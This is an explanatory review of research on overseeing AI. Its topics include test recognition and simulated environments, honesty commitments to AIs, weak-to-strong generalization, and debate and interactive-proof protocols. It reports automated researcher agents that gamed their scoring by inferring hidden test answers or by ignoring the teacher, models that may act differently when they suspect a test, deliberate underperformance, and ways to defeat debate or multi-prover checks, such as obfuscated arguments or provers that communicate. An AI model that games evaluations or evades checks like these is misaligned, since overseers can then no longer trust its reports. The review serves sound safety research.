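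Souly and colleagues collected records of their own staff using an AI coding assistant, summarised the tasks, and had Sonnet 4.5 simulate them. They then showed models one real transcript and one simulated one, and asked which came from a test. The pre-release Opus 4.5 did best, answering correctly 62% of the time, while most of the models did worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

Flaws in the simulation may not fully explain even the 62%. All the real transcripts came from Sonnet 4.5, while each model's simulated transcripts showed its own work. Opus 4.5 might therefore have noticed a difference in style between the two models. Li and colleagues found that such differences can affect these judgments.

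So a somewhat weaker model can create surroundings that a stronger one struggles to tell from real ones, at least for ordinary tasks. The weaker model had considerable help, though, because people had designed the simulation around a real product and the tasks came from real records. Each conversation was also short compared with months of warehouse reports, and the weaker model could return to an earlier point in the conversation if the stronger model became suspicious.

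The simulation was less convincing when the task gave the target a chance to sabotage safety research. All the models tested for recognition found these transcripts more test-like than the real ones. Better simulation may not close this gap, because some of it came from the tasks themselves. Souly and colleagues expect more capable models to recognise such tests more easily.

### Saying so, believing it and acting on it

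A model that identifies a test when asked might not have considered the question unprompted. Li and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on what models notice by themselves. The bound holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has established.

Souly and colleagues also counted how often models mentioned, without prompting, that they might be in a test. The pre-release Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases when it answered without extended reasoning and 17.1% when it reasoned first, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.5 was slightly better at recognising tests but mentioned them about half as often, so the rate of mentions is a poor measure of the ability to recognise them. A mention also does not show that the model believed it was being tested, because models often raised the possibility and later reasoned confidently as if the situation were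 real.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared the internal activity of six open-weights models on prompts that described a real user and prompts that described an evaluator, then used the difference to score new prompts. At its best, this score separated test prompts from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. But the test prompts came from a benchmark and the real ones from users' chats, so the score could partly reflect differences in subject or style, and it doesn't establish that the models believed they were being tested.

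They then had GPT-5.4 judge whether the models' answers to 1,000 of the test prompts showed awareness of being tested. At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed none. The internal signal hardly predicted which answers would show awareness, with a correlation below 0.19 in every model. In most models, a random direction predicted this about as well. But the low rate of stated awareness depends heavily on how the judge scores it. When the judge used a scale from 0 to 100 instead of a cautious scale from 0 to 3, it scored more than half of the answers from the trained versions of one model family, Olmo3, above zero.

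Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. According to a review by Heidari and colleagues, one group of researchers found that saying they were being tested had little causal effect on how open-weights reasoning models behaved on benchmarks. Another group found that it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests, and a third found that models were less likely to take covert actions when they reasoned about being in a test. In a fourth study, models trained on documents about how evaluations work scored as safer without mentioning tests.

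A model could therefore act on a suspicion it never states, or state one and ignore it. The warehouse firm would want to know whether its ordering model buys differently when it has reason to doubt a report. Asking the model whether it trusts the report would be easier, but its answer might not predict what it buys.

### The cost to true messages

Once a target expects deception, it has reason to discount honest messages as well. Suppose real shortages occur on 10% of days. Honest reports mention every real shortage and never a false one, while invented reports claim a shortage every day. If p is the probability that the reports are invented, the ordering model should believe a reported shortage with probability

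0.1 / (0.1(1 − p) + p).

This is about 92% when p is 1%, about 50% when p is 11%, and 18% when p is 50%. An ordering model that buys only when a shortage is more likely than not would therefore start to ignore true reports of shortages long before it concluded that the reports were probably false.

The ordering model also regains trust slowly. After six inconsistencies, the odds that the reports are invented are about 7 to 1. If the reporting model is honest and inconsistencies turn up in 10% of checks, the ordering model will typically need about 57 more checks to bring the odds back to 1 to 99. It will need more if it suspects the reporting model of behaving well only temporarily.

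When developers test a model with false scenarios, the model may notice. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model had mentioned being in a test so often. Using false scenarios may also leave developers unable to make believable promises. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden imagines that a future AI has goals its developers did not intend, and that they offer to pay it for evidence of those goals. An AI that has been through many made-up situations could reasonably suspect that the offer is another one and that it won't be paid.

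If the AI gives up c by accepting the offer and receives v only when the offer is genuine, it gains on average only if qv is greater than c, where q is the probability that the offer is genuine. If it thinks one such offer in 20 is genuine, the payment has to be worth more than 20 times what the AI gives up, which even a generous developer might be unable to offer.

### Honesty and realistic tests

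Finnveden argues that trustworthy communication would let people and AIs make deals that benefit both, in cases where they might otherwise come into conflict. He also thinks that some kinds of deception may be morally wrong if AIs' interests matter in their own right. He makes three proposals, which developers could adopt together:

- Never deceive AIs about deals, including through experiments that closely resemble a real offer.
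- Choose a particular piece of text, an "honesty string", and never lie to an AI when that text is in its context.
- Compensate AIs for harm they suffer as a result of helping people, especially if someone deceived them about the situation.

Safety tests often need false scenarios. A developer can't safely test whether a model would try to escape human control by giving it a real opportunity. If the developer announces each test, it learns only how the model behaves when the model knows someone is watching. Researchers also learn how models generalise by putting them in strange situations, some of which will never occur.

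Finnveden accepts this and does not want developers to give up such tests. He suggests telling models that some of what they see will be false, without saying which parts. In his view, the models would then be uncertain but not deceived, and developers would keep most of the benefit. This seems right for tests of whether a model behaves well when it can't rule out that a situation is real. The warning would work less well for a test that depends on the model being sure the situation is real.

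He objects to a past experiment in which researchers offered a model a deal for revealing hidden goals and did not follow through when it confessed. He is more favourable to one in which researchers offered Claude a deal for revealing its disagreement with its training and kept their main commitments, although he thinks they should have warned Claude that other details in the prompt might be false.

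Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns these ideas into rules a company could adopt. Only designated staff could put statements between honesty tags, and software would remove the tags from anything users wrote. The company would log every use, and a compliance officer would publish a report each quarter. The policy would allow false statements between the tags in the text used for a model's initial training, and in tests of models that had learned not to trust the tags.

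The policy can't entirely remove the conflict with testing. If researchers could run any experiment, they might invent a company with an equally serious honesty policy and have it lie. An AI that knew about such experiments could not be sure that the real policy was genuine. Forethought therefore proposes that the company should not make false offers of cooperation to models that don't know about the policy, with a narrow exception for models that must withstand any possible input.

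Public commitments might help, because future models would learn about them from many discussions in their training data, and those discussions would be hard to fake. An honesty string is easier to fake, since anyone who can write to the model's context could include it. Finnveden considered a cryptographic signature instead but knows of no way for a language model to verify one without outside tools. The model would still have to trust the software that controls what it reads.

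## Training a stronger model on a weaker model's judgments

A developer who can change a model's weights can steer it without convincing it that a message is true. Suppose the warehouse firm wants a large model to check suppliers' invoices, but its only training examples are invoices that a small, error-prone model has marked "correct" or "wrong". A large model trained on those marks might learn to make the same mistakes. It might also learn the intended task and do it much better than the small model.

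In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested which of these happens. The title is their term for cases in which the large model (the student) outperforms the small one (the teacher).

### Measuring how much the student recovers

The experiment has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples.
2. Train a large model on those labels.
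3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it can do the task. Its score is the ceiling.

The result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is (75 − 60)/(90 − 60) = 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

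The PGR can mislead because it is a ratio. If the teacher scores 80% and the ceiling is 82%, one percentage point gained by luck adds 0.5 to the PGR. A better student can also have a lower PGR. In an image recognition test, Burns and colleagues used a teacher that was right 56.6% of the time. One student reached 60.7% with a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 0.58. A stronger student reached 64.2%, but its ceiling was 74.9%, so its PGR was 0.42.

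### The original results

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest trained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Most successful change |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tests with two possible answers | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers raised the PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the widest gap |
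| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, above 0.4 for some small gaps | Training a chain of models, each somewhat larger than the last |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the text of the answers added 0.1 to 0.2 |

A wider gap did not always hurt. On the language tests, larger students recovered more of the gap, while on chess they recovered less.

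The weak result in the last row matters most for safety. Developers train chat models using scores from a reward model, which is a model that predicts people's preferences. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human ratings would probably work poorly for models much more capable than the people rating them.

### Why a student can outperform its teacher

A large model has usually learned a lot about a task before anyone trains it on labels, so the labels mainly have to show which task the trainer wants. On several of the language tests, the largest models did about as well after seeing five correct examples in a prompt as after full training, which suggests they needed little teaching.

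Burns and colleagues also used correct answers to train a linear classifier on the students' internal activity. The classifier was right 72% of the time on the original models and 78% after the models had trained on weak labels. Training on labels that were partly wrong had made the right answers easier to extract from the students' activity.

The teacher's mistakes also have to be hard to copy. If the student copied its teacher perfectly, the teacher would fully control its answers and the PGR would be 0. Larger students agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller ones did, even though the training rewarded agreement. But when Burns and colleagues added the teacher's answer to every question, which made copying trivial, the average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

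Future models may be very good at predicting what people will say because they have trained on so much human writing. Such a model could learn to give the answers its human trainers would give, even when those answers are wrong. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their results may be too optimistic for this reason.

Long training can have a similar effect. On the language tests, stopping when the student was most accurate would have raised the PGR by 0.15, but finding that point required the correct answers. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses the same pattern mathematically for a small neural network. With plenty of data, the student corrects its teacher's labels early in training, but further training can then make the student worse.

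### Random and systematic errors

Suppose the firm receives five kinds of invoice in equal numbers, and the small model marks 100 of each. It gets 400 of the 500 right. For each kind, the student learns to give every invoice the mark that the small model gave more often.

| Kind of invoice | Correct marks if errors are random | Correct marks if errors are systematic |
|---|---|---|
| Cartons | about 80 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
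| Transport | about 80 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Storage | about 80 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Repairs | about 80 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Foreign currency | about 80 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| **Student's accuracy afterwards** | **100%** | **80%** |

The teacher is right 80% of the time in both columns. With random errors, the correct mark is the most common one in every row, and the PGR is 1. With systematic errors, the student learns to misjudge every foreign invoice, so the PGR is 0, and more examples would not raise it.

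A real student is more complex, because it may already have a single concept of a correct invoice that covers all five kinds. That concept fits 80% of the systematic marks. The rule "correct, except that foreign invoices are reversed" fits them all but is more complicated. The student may therefore start with the right concept and learn the exception only after more training, which would explain why stopping early helps.

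Burns and colleagues ran a similar comparison on science questions. When they made a teacher's errors random, the student became much more accurate than the labels it had learned from. When the teacher used a subset of the student's internal features, so that the student could reproduce its errors exactly, the student improved little on the labels. They then added random errors to this teacher's labels. The student's accuracy came close to the teacher's original accuracy, so it had learned the teacher's own mistakes but not the random errors.

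### What the theory predicts

The same distinction has a simple mathematical form when the answer is a number. If many teachers trained on different samples estimate the same quantity, their average squared error is

(average estimate − truth)² + variance of the estimates.

Suppose a delivery takes 10 days, the teachers' estimates average 11, and their variance is 4. The teachers' average squared error is 1 + 4 = 5. A student that always answers 11 has a squared error of 1. It loses all the variance but keeps the one-day bias that the teachers share.

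Building on this idea, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) find in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* that a student is more likely to outperform its teacher if it comes close to the average of the teachers that different training samples could have produced. They also relate the student's expected gain to how much it disagrees with its teacher. In the delivery example, the student's gain is 5 − 1 = 4, which is also the average squared difference between its answer and the teachers'. But disagreement alone is not enough. A student that always answered 14 would disagree with the teachers more, but its squared error would be 16.

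The student can have a much smaller error than its teacher. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies two-layer networks in which training changes only the last layer. Under favourable conditions, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so making the teacher's error ten times smaller makes the student's a hundred times smaller. The paper also identifies conditions under which the student does no better than the teacher.

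A student does not necessarily need to be larger than its teacher to outperform it. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) considers two models of equal capacity that follow the same training rule. With limited examples, the student can't reproduce its teacher exactly, so it may not copy some of the teacher's errors.

The discussion so far concerns noise. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), which analyses linear models, finds that a student can reduce the effect of a teacher's random errors, but that a teacher's structural deficiency limits what the student can learn. A teacher that always ignores an invoice's currency has such a deficiency, and the student may give up knowledge it already had in order to match the teacher's labels.

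*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) shows in a mathematical model that a student with enough examples does at least as well as its teacher if both learned from the same mix of groups, but that this isn't guaranteed if the mixes differed. For example, a student whose examples are 40% foreign invoices may learn poorly from a teacher trained when only 5% were foreign.

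### Later methods

Most improvements reduce the student's reliance on labels that are likely to be wrong. The change that Burns and colleagues found most successful on language tests trains the student towards

(1 − α) × teacher's probability + α × student's own answer,

where the student's own answer counts as 0 or 1, and α rises to 0.75 for the largest students. If the teacher gives an invoice a 20% chance of being correct and the student thinks it is correct, the training target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8. The student's opinion outweighs its teacher's.

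*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a model to predict which questions the student can already answer. It uses the student's own labels for those questions and a smoothed version of the teacher's labels for the rest. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses examples with known answers to train a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activity whether a label is right. It keeps only the labels the network rates highest. It describes the results as "near-lossless", with students of up to 14 billion weights and teachers of about 1 billion or fewer.

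With several weak teachers, the student can learn to give more weight to the reliable ones, as in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025). This presumably helps less if all the teachers make the same mistake. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the weak model criticises the student's work instead of labelling it, because a model may be able to comment usefully on a problem it can't solve. However, the critique must not be misleading. Debates between stronger models might also produce better labels.

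A teacher smaller than its student can also help when the student first learns to predict text. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), smaller teachers improved students' accuracy on later tests, but a student with 8 billion weights became worse at predicting the kind of text it had trained on.

### Automated researchers

The highest reported scores come from AI agents that did the research themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a teacher with 0.5 billion weights and a student with 4 billion. The task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred, much like the task the original experiments had done badly on. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

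After some tuning, the best method in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) also worked on other tasks, with a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.94 for judging answers to mathematical problems and 0.47 for judging code. Another method had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on code.

In a test with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system, the method improved the result by only half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they did not draw out the larger model's knowledge well enough. (According to Anthropic's summary, the test used the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues describe the method as one that had scored 0.78.) So far, nearly complete recovery of the gap has been shown only for small models and particular datasets.

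The agents also had help that a developer facing the real problem would lack. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR each time, which can only be calculated using the correct answers. Some agents exploited this by working out hidden test answers from changes in the score. Others ignored the teacher, for instance by running the code they were supposed to judge. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught, but even the agents that didn't cheat chose methods by their test scores.

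In a later project, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents worked to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, and the agents' best methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers. But Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that public benchmarks can measure, and they contrast these with tasks where only fallible human judgment can stop a flawed method from being used.

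### How much the teacher contributes

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, starts by searching the student's internal activity for a direction that separates better answers from worse ones. The search uses no labels, so it doesn't determine which end of the direction corresponds to better answers. The method then picks the end that agrees with most of the teacher's labels.

Even a poor teacher is usually good enough for this step. If it is right 60% of the time and its errors are independent, there is about a 98% chance that most of 101 labels will be correct. Later stages of the method also use the labels, but this step shows how a small amount of information from a weak system can select a skill the strong one already has. If the teacher is wrong on most examples, the same step selects the opposite of what the trainer wanted.

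A high PGR is therefore poor evidence that the teacher controls the student. The student achieves it by answering differently from its teacher when the teacher is wrong, which benefits the trainer only if the student's own concept of the task matches the trainer's. That seems likely for invoices but less certain for a task such as judging whether a plan is safe, where a capable student might have several concepts that agree on all the easy examples.

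### From a better average to control

None of these students had a reason to resist. Burns and colleagues assume that a model that has had only its initial training has no long-term goals that would lead it to deceive its trainers. A student with such goals might learn the labels well and still behave differently after training, and overseeing a system that resists is harder.

Average scores also barely reflect performance on rare cases. Suppose the firm receives 10,000 invoices a year and 10 are skilful forgeries. A student that approves all ten loses 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR falls by about 0.003, which no experiment of this kind would detect.

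Training may help least in the cases that a weak teacher can't judge. Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles with correct answers. The models got better on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did about as well as before or slightly worse. A trainer who could check only easy puzzles would have seen the models improve and missed the lack of improvement on the hardest ones.

### Students that go wrong where the teacher is unsure

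In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained a stronger student model on a weak teacher's labels of which of two answers was less harmful, and also gave the student a competing aim. In one version, training also rewarded the student for harmful choices. In another, the student also learned from examples of helpful answers, and being helpful can conflict with avoiding harm.

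Yang and colleagues then looked at the questions that a student got right without the competing aim but wrong with it. Their "deception score" is the share of these new errors that occurred on questions where the strong model, after training on correct labels, was confident of the right answer but the teacher was not. When students predicted preferences as reward models do, all the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 with the weakest teacher. Scores were higher with stronger students and weaker teachers.

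Some of that rise occurs because a stronger student knows the answers to more questions that its teacher can't answer. But the score rose faster than the share of those questions, and Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger models are more prone to deceive.

The word "deceive" may be too strong. Suppose the competing aim pushes a student from giving the harmless answer a 60% probability to giving it 40%. If the teacher gives that answer a probability of q, the push raises the usual training penalty by

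(2q − 1) × ln(0.6/0.4).

The increase is about 0.36 when the teacher is 95% sure and 0.04 when it is 55% sure. The teacher's labels therefore counteract the competing aim nine times as strongly where the teacher is confident, so new errors should occur mostly where it is unsure, even if the student has no information about what the teacher knows. This would also be consistent with a test in which training only on the teacher's correct, confident labels did not help, because those labels do nothing to counteract the competing aim elsewhere. It is less clear whether this explains why the score rose so fast with the student's strength.

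The cause may not matter much to the firm, since an invoice checker that fails only on foreign invoices will look reliable to a small model that can't read them. Training through an intermediate model can narrow the teacher's blind spot. Yang and colleagues found that this lowered the deception score, though many such errors remained.

Better training may narrow the difference further. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally* describes a 2026 study in which one group of researchers taught a model to underperform on purpose, and another group recovered 88–99% of its performance using weak supervisors and ten verified answers. Ten verified answers are easy to get for mathematics or code, but a developer might not have even one for work that nobody can check.

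## Checking answers the overseer could not have found

A weak overseer can sometimes check an answer that it could not have found. Suppose the ordering model outputs a plan for fitting 60 orders into three lorries without overloading any of them, listing the orders for each lorry. A small program can't try all of the roughly 4 × 10²⁸ ways to divide 60 orders among three lorries, but it can check the plan by adding up the 60 weights, one lorry at a time.

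If the ordering model claims that no division works, it has no such list to show. Complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory problems require, have found that a weak party can still check many claims of this kind by asking the right questions. In an interactive proof, a powerful party called the prover makes a claim, and a limited party called the verifier questions the prover before accepting or rejecting the claim. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but any prover has only a small probability of convincing it of a false one.

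### Two graphs and a secret coin

A graph is a set of points with links between some of them. Two graphs have the same structure if renaming the points of one produces the other. For example, six points can form one ring or two separate triangles. Every point has two links in both graphs, but no renaming turns the ring into the triangles. Larger graphs can be much harder to compare by trying every renaming, since 20 points have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them.

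A prover that says two graphs have the same structure can simply give the renaming. If it says that they differ, the verifier can test the claim in three steps:

1. It tosses a coin in secret to pick one of the two graphs.
2. It shuffles the names of that graph's points and sends the result to the prover.
3. It asks the prover which graph the shuffled one came from.

If the graphs differ, the shuffled graph matches only one of them, and a powerful enough prover will always give the right answer. If they are the same, any shuffled graph is equally likely to have come from either. Even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess, and it will be right half the time. Its chance of guessing right in ten rounds in a row is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

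That figure is the chance that a false claim passes, which differs from the chance that a claim is false once it has passed. If 99% of a prover's claims were false, about 9% of those that passed ten rounds would still be false. Ten more rounds would reduce this to about 0.01%.

The verifier relies on secret randomness rather than intelligence for its protection. It only tosses a coin, shuffles some names and compares the prover's answer with its own record of the toss. When the graphs are the same, the question contains no information about the coin, so a more intelligent prover gains nothing. But a prover that could see the coin would pass every round, whatever the graphs were.

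### Adding an opponent

Interactive proofs let a verifier that works in polynomial time check claims about any problem in a class called PSPACE. Polynomial time means that the verifier's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time.

The method behind this result needs a full mathematical description of the computation. But whether a contract is fair, for example, depends partly on human judgment, which nobody can write down as a formula. Theorists represent such judgment as an oracle, something that answers questions without revealing how. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that the classical result does not carry over to computations that consult an oracle. One way to recover the result is to add a second prover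 that argues against the first.

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed checking such answers through debate. Two AI systems take turns defending different answers to a question, and a human or a weaker model decides who won. Each debater is supposed to gain by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge has to settle only the final point of disagreement.

For example, suppose a judge has to decide whether White can force a win in a board game where each side makes ten moves and always has ten options. There are 10²⁰ possible games, far too many for the judge to examine. But if one debater plays White, the other plays Black, and both play perfectly, the judge only has to watch 20 moves and see who wins.

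Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a polynomial-time judge can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE by judging a debate between two AI systems, if both play optimally. Without the debate, the same judge can settle only problems solvable in polynomial time. The result also holds for computations that consult an oracle.

Chen, Kalai and Xi point out that the result requires the debaters to have the right incentives and equal computational abilities, and one of them to be truthful. The last condition depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which may not hold for every question. For example, if two copies of the ordering model both favour Brook, they might argue at length about how many cartons to buy from Brook without mentioning that Arden is cheaper.

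### Flaws that the honest debater cannot find

A truthful debater may be unable to refute a false argument, because a dishonest debater can build one whose flaw is extremely hard to find. Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime. The honest debater can run a quick test that proves this false but doesn't reveal a divisor. The dishonest debater then splits its claim into two parts, that the number has no divisor in the lower half of the possible range and that it has none in the upper half. If the number is the product of two different primes, exactly one part is false, but the honest debater can't tell which.

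The honest debater can only guess which part to dispute, and the dishonest debater can keep splitting whichever part it picks. After ten splits, the honest debater's chance of having guessed right every time is 1 in 1,024, by the same arithmetic that protected the verifier in the graph test, and the remaining range is still far too large to search.

In this example the judge could run the quick test itself, but many questions have no such test. The judge also can't reject every argument in which nobody finds a flaw, because that would mean rejecting sound arguments too.

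Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) offer one reply in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. In their protocols, the honest debater needs only polynomial time, and a dishonest one gains nothing from having exponentially more. In a simple version, both debaters accept a fixed procedure for answering the question. One writes out every step, and the other points to a step it considers wrong. The judge checks only that step, so its work stays small even if the procedure has a million steps. An honest opponent can find the first mistake by following the same procedure.

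This also assumes that a suitable procedure exists, one short enough for the honest debater to carry out and with steps simple enough for the judge to check. The dishonest debater can't choose a route that hides its mistake, but the honest debater also loses the use of any knowledge it can't set out in the agreed form. If the ordering model predicts sales well from patterns it can't explain step by step, this kind of debate won't help it defend a correct forecast.

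The same researchers' *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) drops the requirement that the honest debater find the flaw. The prover breaks its claim into smaller ones, and an opponent called the estimator assigns each a probability. The prover then picks an estimate to dispute, and the process repeats with that smaller claim. In the example of the 600-digit number, an honest estimator could say that the divisor is equally likely to be in either half, without having to know which half it is in.

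This protocol assumes that the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probability estimates don't change the conclusion much. Suppose an argument has 100 independent steps, all of which must be right. The conclusion is 37% likely if each step is 99% likely, but 90% likely if each step is 99.9% likely. Changing the estimate for each step by less than one percentage point therefore changes whether the judge should believe the argument, and the protocol gives no guarantee for arguments this sensitive.

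### A judge with almost no memory

A judge can sometimes decide a long debate without being able to remember it. In *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error*, Gezer (2026) considers a verifier whose memory stays the same size however long the question is, so it couldn't count the words in a long document. Gezer proves that this verifier can still judge debates about every problem in P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

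The debaters go through a computation by a simple machine that reads the question in several places at once. At each step, the prover reports the symbol in every place. The verifier can follow only one place, so it secretly picks one at random and rejects the claim if the report for that place is wrong.

If the machine reads in four places, Gezer's proof relies on at least a 1 in 8 chance of catching a false report in each round. A prover that has to lie in every round then has less than a 1% chance of going undetected for 35 rounds. The verifier needs 70 coin tosses for those rounds, regardless of the question's length.

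In earlier versions, a verifier that missed a lie could get stuck in a simulation that never ended. Gezer therefore lets the opposing debater, the refuter, concede a round after noticing a lie. If the verifier also caught the lie, it rejects the claim. Otherwise it starts a new round, and the prover has to risk another lie.

A few secret coin tosses can make up for a weak verifier's tiny memory, but the guarantee holds only if one debater follows the strategy that the proof prescribes. That debater is the prover if the claim is true and the refuter if it is false. If neither debater follows the prescribed strategy, the verifier may run forever.

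### Provers that cannot compare notes

A verifier does not need an honest opponent if it can question two provers separately, as police do with two suspects. The provers may agree on a story beforehand, but neither learns what the verifier asks the other. If their story is false, they risk contradicting each other.

Czerner, Krauss and colleagues (2026) apply this idea in *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations*. Their verifier checks claims that a formula is false whichever of its variables are true. The ordering model's claim that no division of orders works can be written this way. A full proof can be exponentially longer than the formula, but the verifier's running time grows in proportion to the formula's length.

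In tests on formulas with up to 250 variables, a prototype's verifier was several orders of magnitude faster than a program that reads the whole proof, but the provers' work took about 150 times as long as solving the formula.

The verifier cannot check that the provers are separate. If two models can exchange messages during questioning, they can keep a false story consistent. Czerner and colleagues conclude that protocols relying on separate provers are useful for safety but unsuitable where security matters, because the verifier must trust the provers to some extent.

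Separate provers need a different kind of independence than debaters do. Two copies of one model can serve as separate provers even if both try to deceive the verifier, as long as they can't communicate. In a debate, the copies can read everything the other says, but at least one of them has to try to reveal the truth.

### Returning a prover to an earlier state

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the second prover with an earlier state of the first. Someone who controls the computer running an AI model can save the model's state, ask it a question, restore the saved state and ask a different question. The model then answers the second question with no memory of the first.

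Suppose a prover claims to have carried out a long computation, and the verifier asks to see a few entries from its record. If the verifier asks for entry 5 and then entry 9, a dishonest prover can invent an entry 9 that fits what it said about entry 5. If the verifier resets the prover to the same state before each question, each answer can depend only on the entry requested, as if the prover had written down the whole record in advance. Encoding the record with an error-correcting code, which spreads each mistake over many entries, lets the verifier find problems by reading only a few of them.

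Clearing the ordering model's context helped a dishonest reporting model, but here the same power helps the overseer.

The result covers every prover that the verifier can restore completely to a saved state, even one with unlimited computing power. After a restore, the prover's answers must not depend on anything the verifier did after saving that state. The saved state has to include any random numbers the prover uses. The guarantee fails if the prover can store information somewhere the verifier doesn't also restore. A model with access to the internet or a shared folder might easily have such a place.

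The result applies only to computations that Guan and colleagues call robust. These combine ordinary logical operations with short questions to an oracle, and their output stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. To get a wrong output accepted, the prover must therefore give false answers to more than a fraction ε of the questions, and the verifier can look for these by asking the oracle a random sample of the questions. Apart from one-off preparation for each new computation, the verifier can do far less work than repeating the computation would take.

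If ε is 10%, one run of the protocol needs 18 such checks, and a dishonest prover succeeds at most a third of the time. Seven runs reduce that limit to 1 in 2,187 and need 126 checks, even if the computation queries the oracle millions of times.

Suppose a model reports that most of 10,000 invoices arrived on time, and a human expert would say that 80% did. About 3,000 judgments would have to change before the report became wrong, so the claim is robust. But if the model reports that no invoice is forged when ten are, changing ten judgments is enough to hide all the forgeries. The verifier would need about 2,000 checks per run and nearly 14,000 for seven runs, so having the expert look at every invoice once would take fewer checks.

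Chen, Kalai and Xi had already constructed proofs for robust computations with one prover and no rewinding, but the verifier had to do substantially more work. Their paper also explains why some condition like robustness is necessary. If the output depends on every answer from the oracle, the verifier can't safely skip any.

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on a simple task with images of handwritten digits. A small classifier guessed the digit from six visible pixels, and the computation took a majority vote over many such guesses. The largest test used about 67 million guesses, but the verifier typically checked only 80 and took about an eighth as long as a direct computation. The prover took about 60 times as long as the direct computation.

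The paper acknowledges that a verifier could estimate a majority vote by sampling guesses without any prover, so the test shows that the protocol runs but not that it was needed. The paper also assumes that saving and restoring the prover takes no time, but copying a real model's state does take time.

### Experiments with weaker judges

Most experiments on debate use a much less formal procedure, in which a person or a language model reads the arguments and picks a side. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer.

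In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had models debate questions about a passage that the judge couldn't see. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and more persuasive debaters helped them further. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues extended this work to subjects such as mathematics, coding and logic. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, it did not consistently do better with debate than when answering alone. So some of the earlier benefit probably came from giving the judge evidence it lacked rather than from helping it reason.

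In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied the harder case, in which the judge can see everything. A strong model proposed a solution to a coding problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it. A second copy of the model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

The judges' scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The last column shows how many points the judge's score rose or fell when a debate with the critic replaced consultancy.

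| Task | Debater (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
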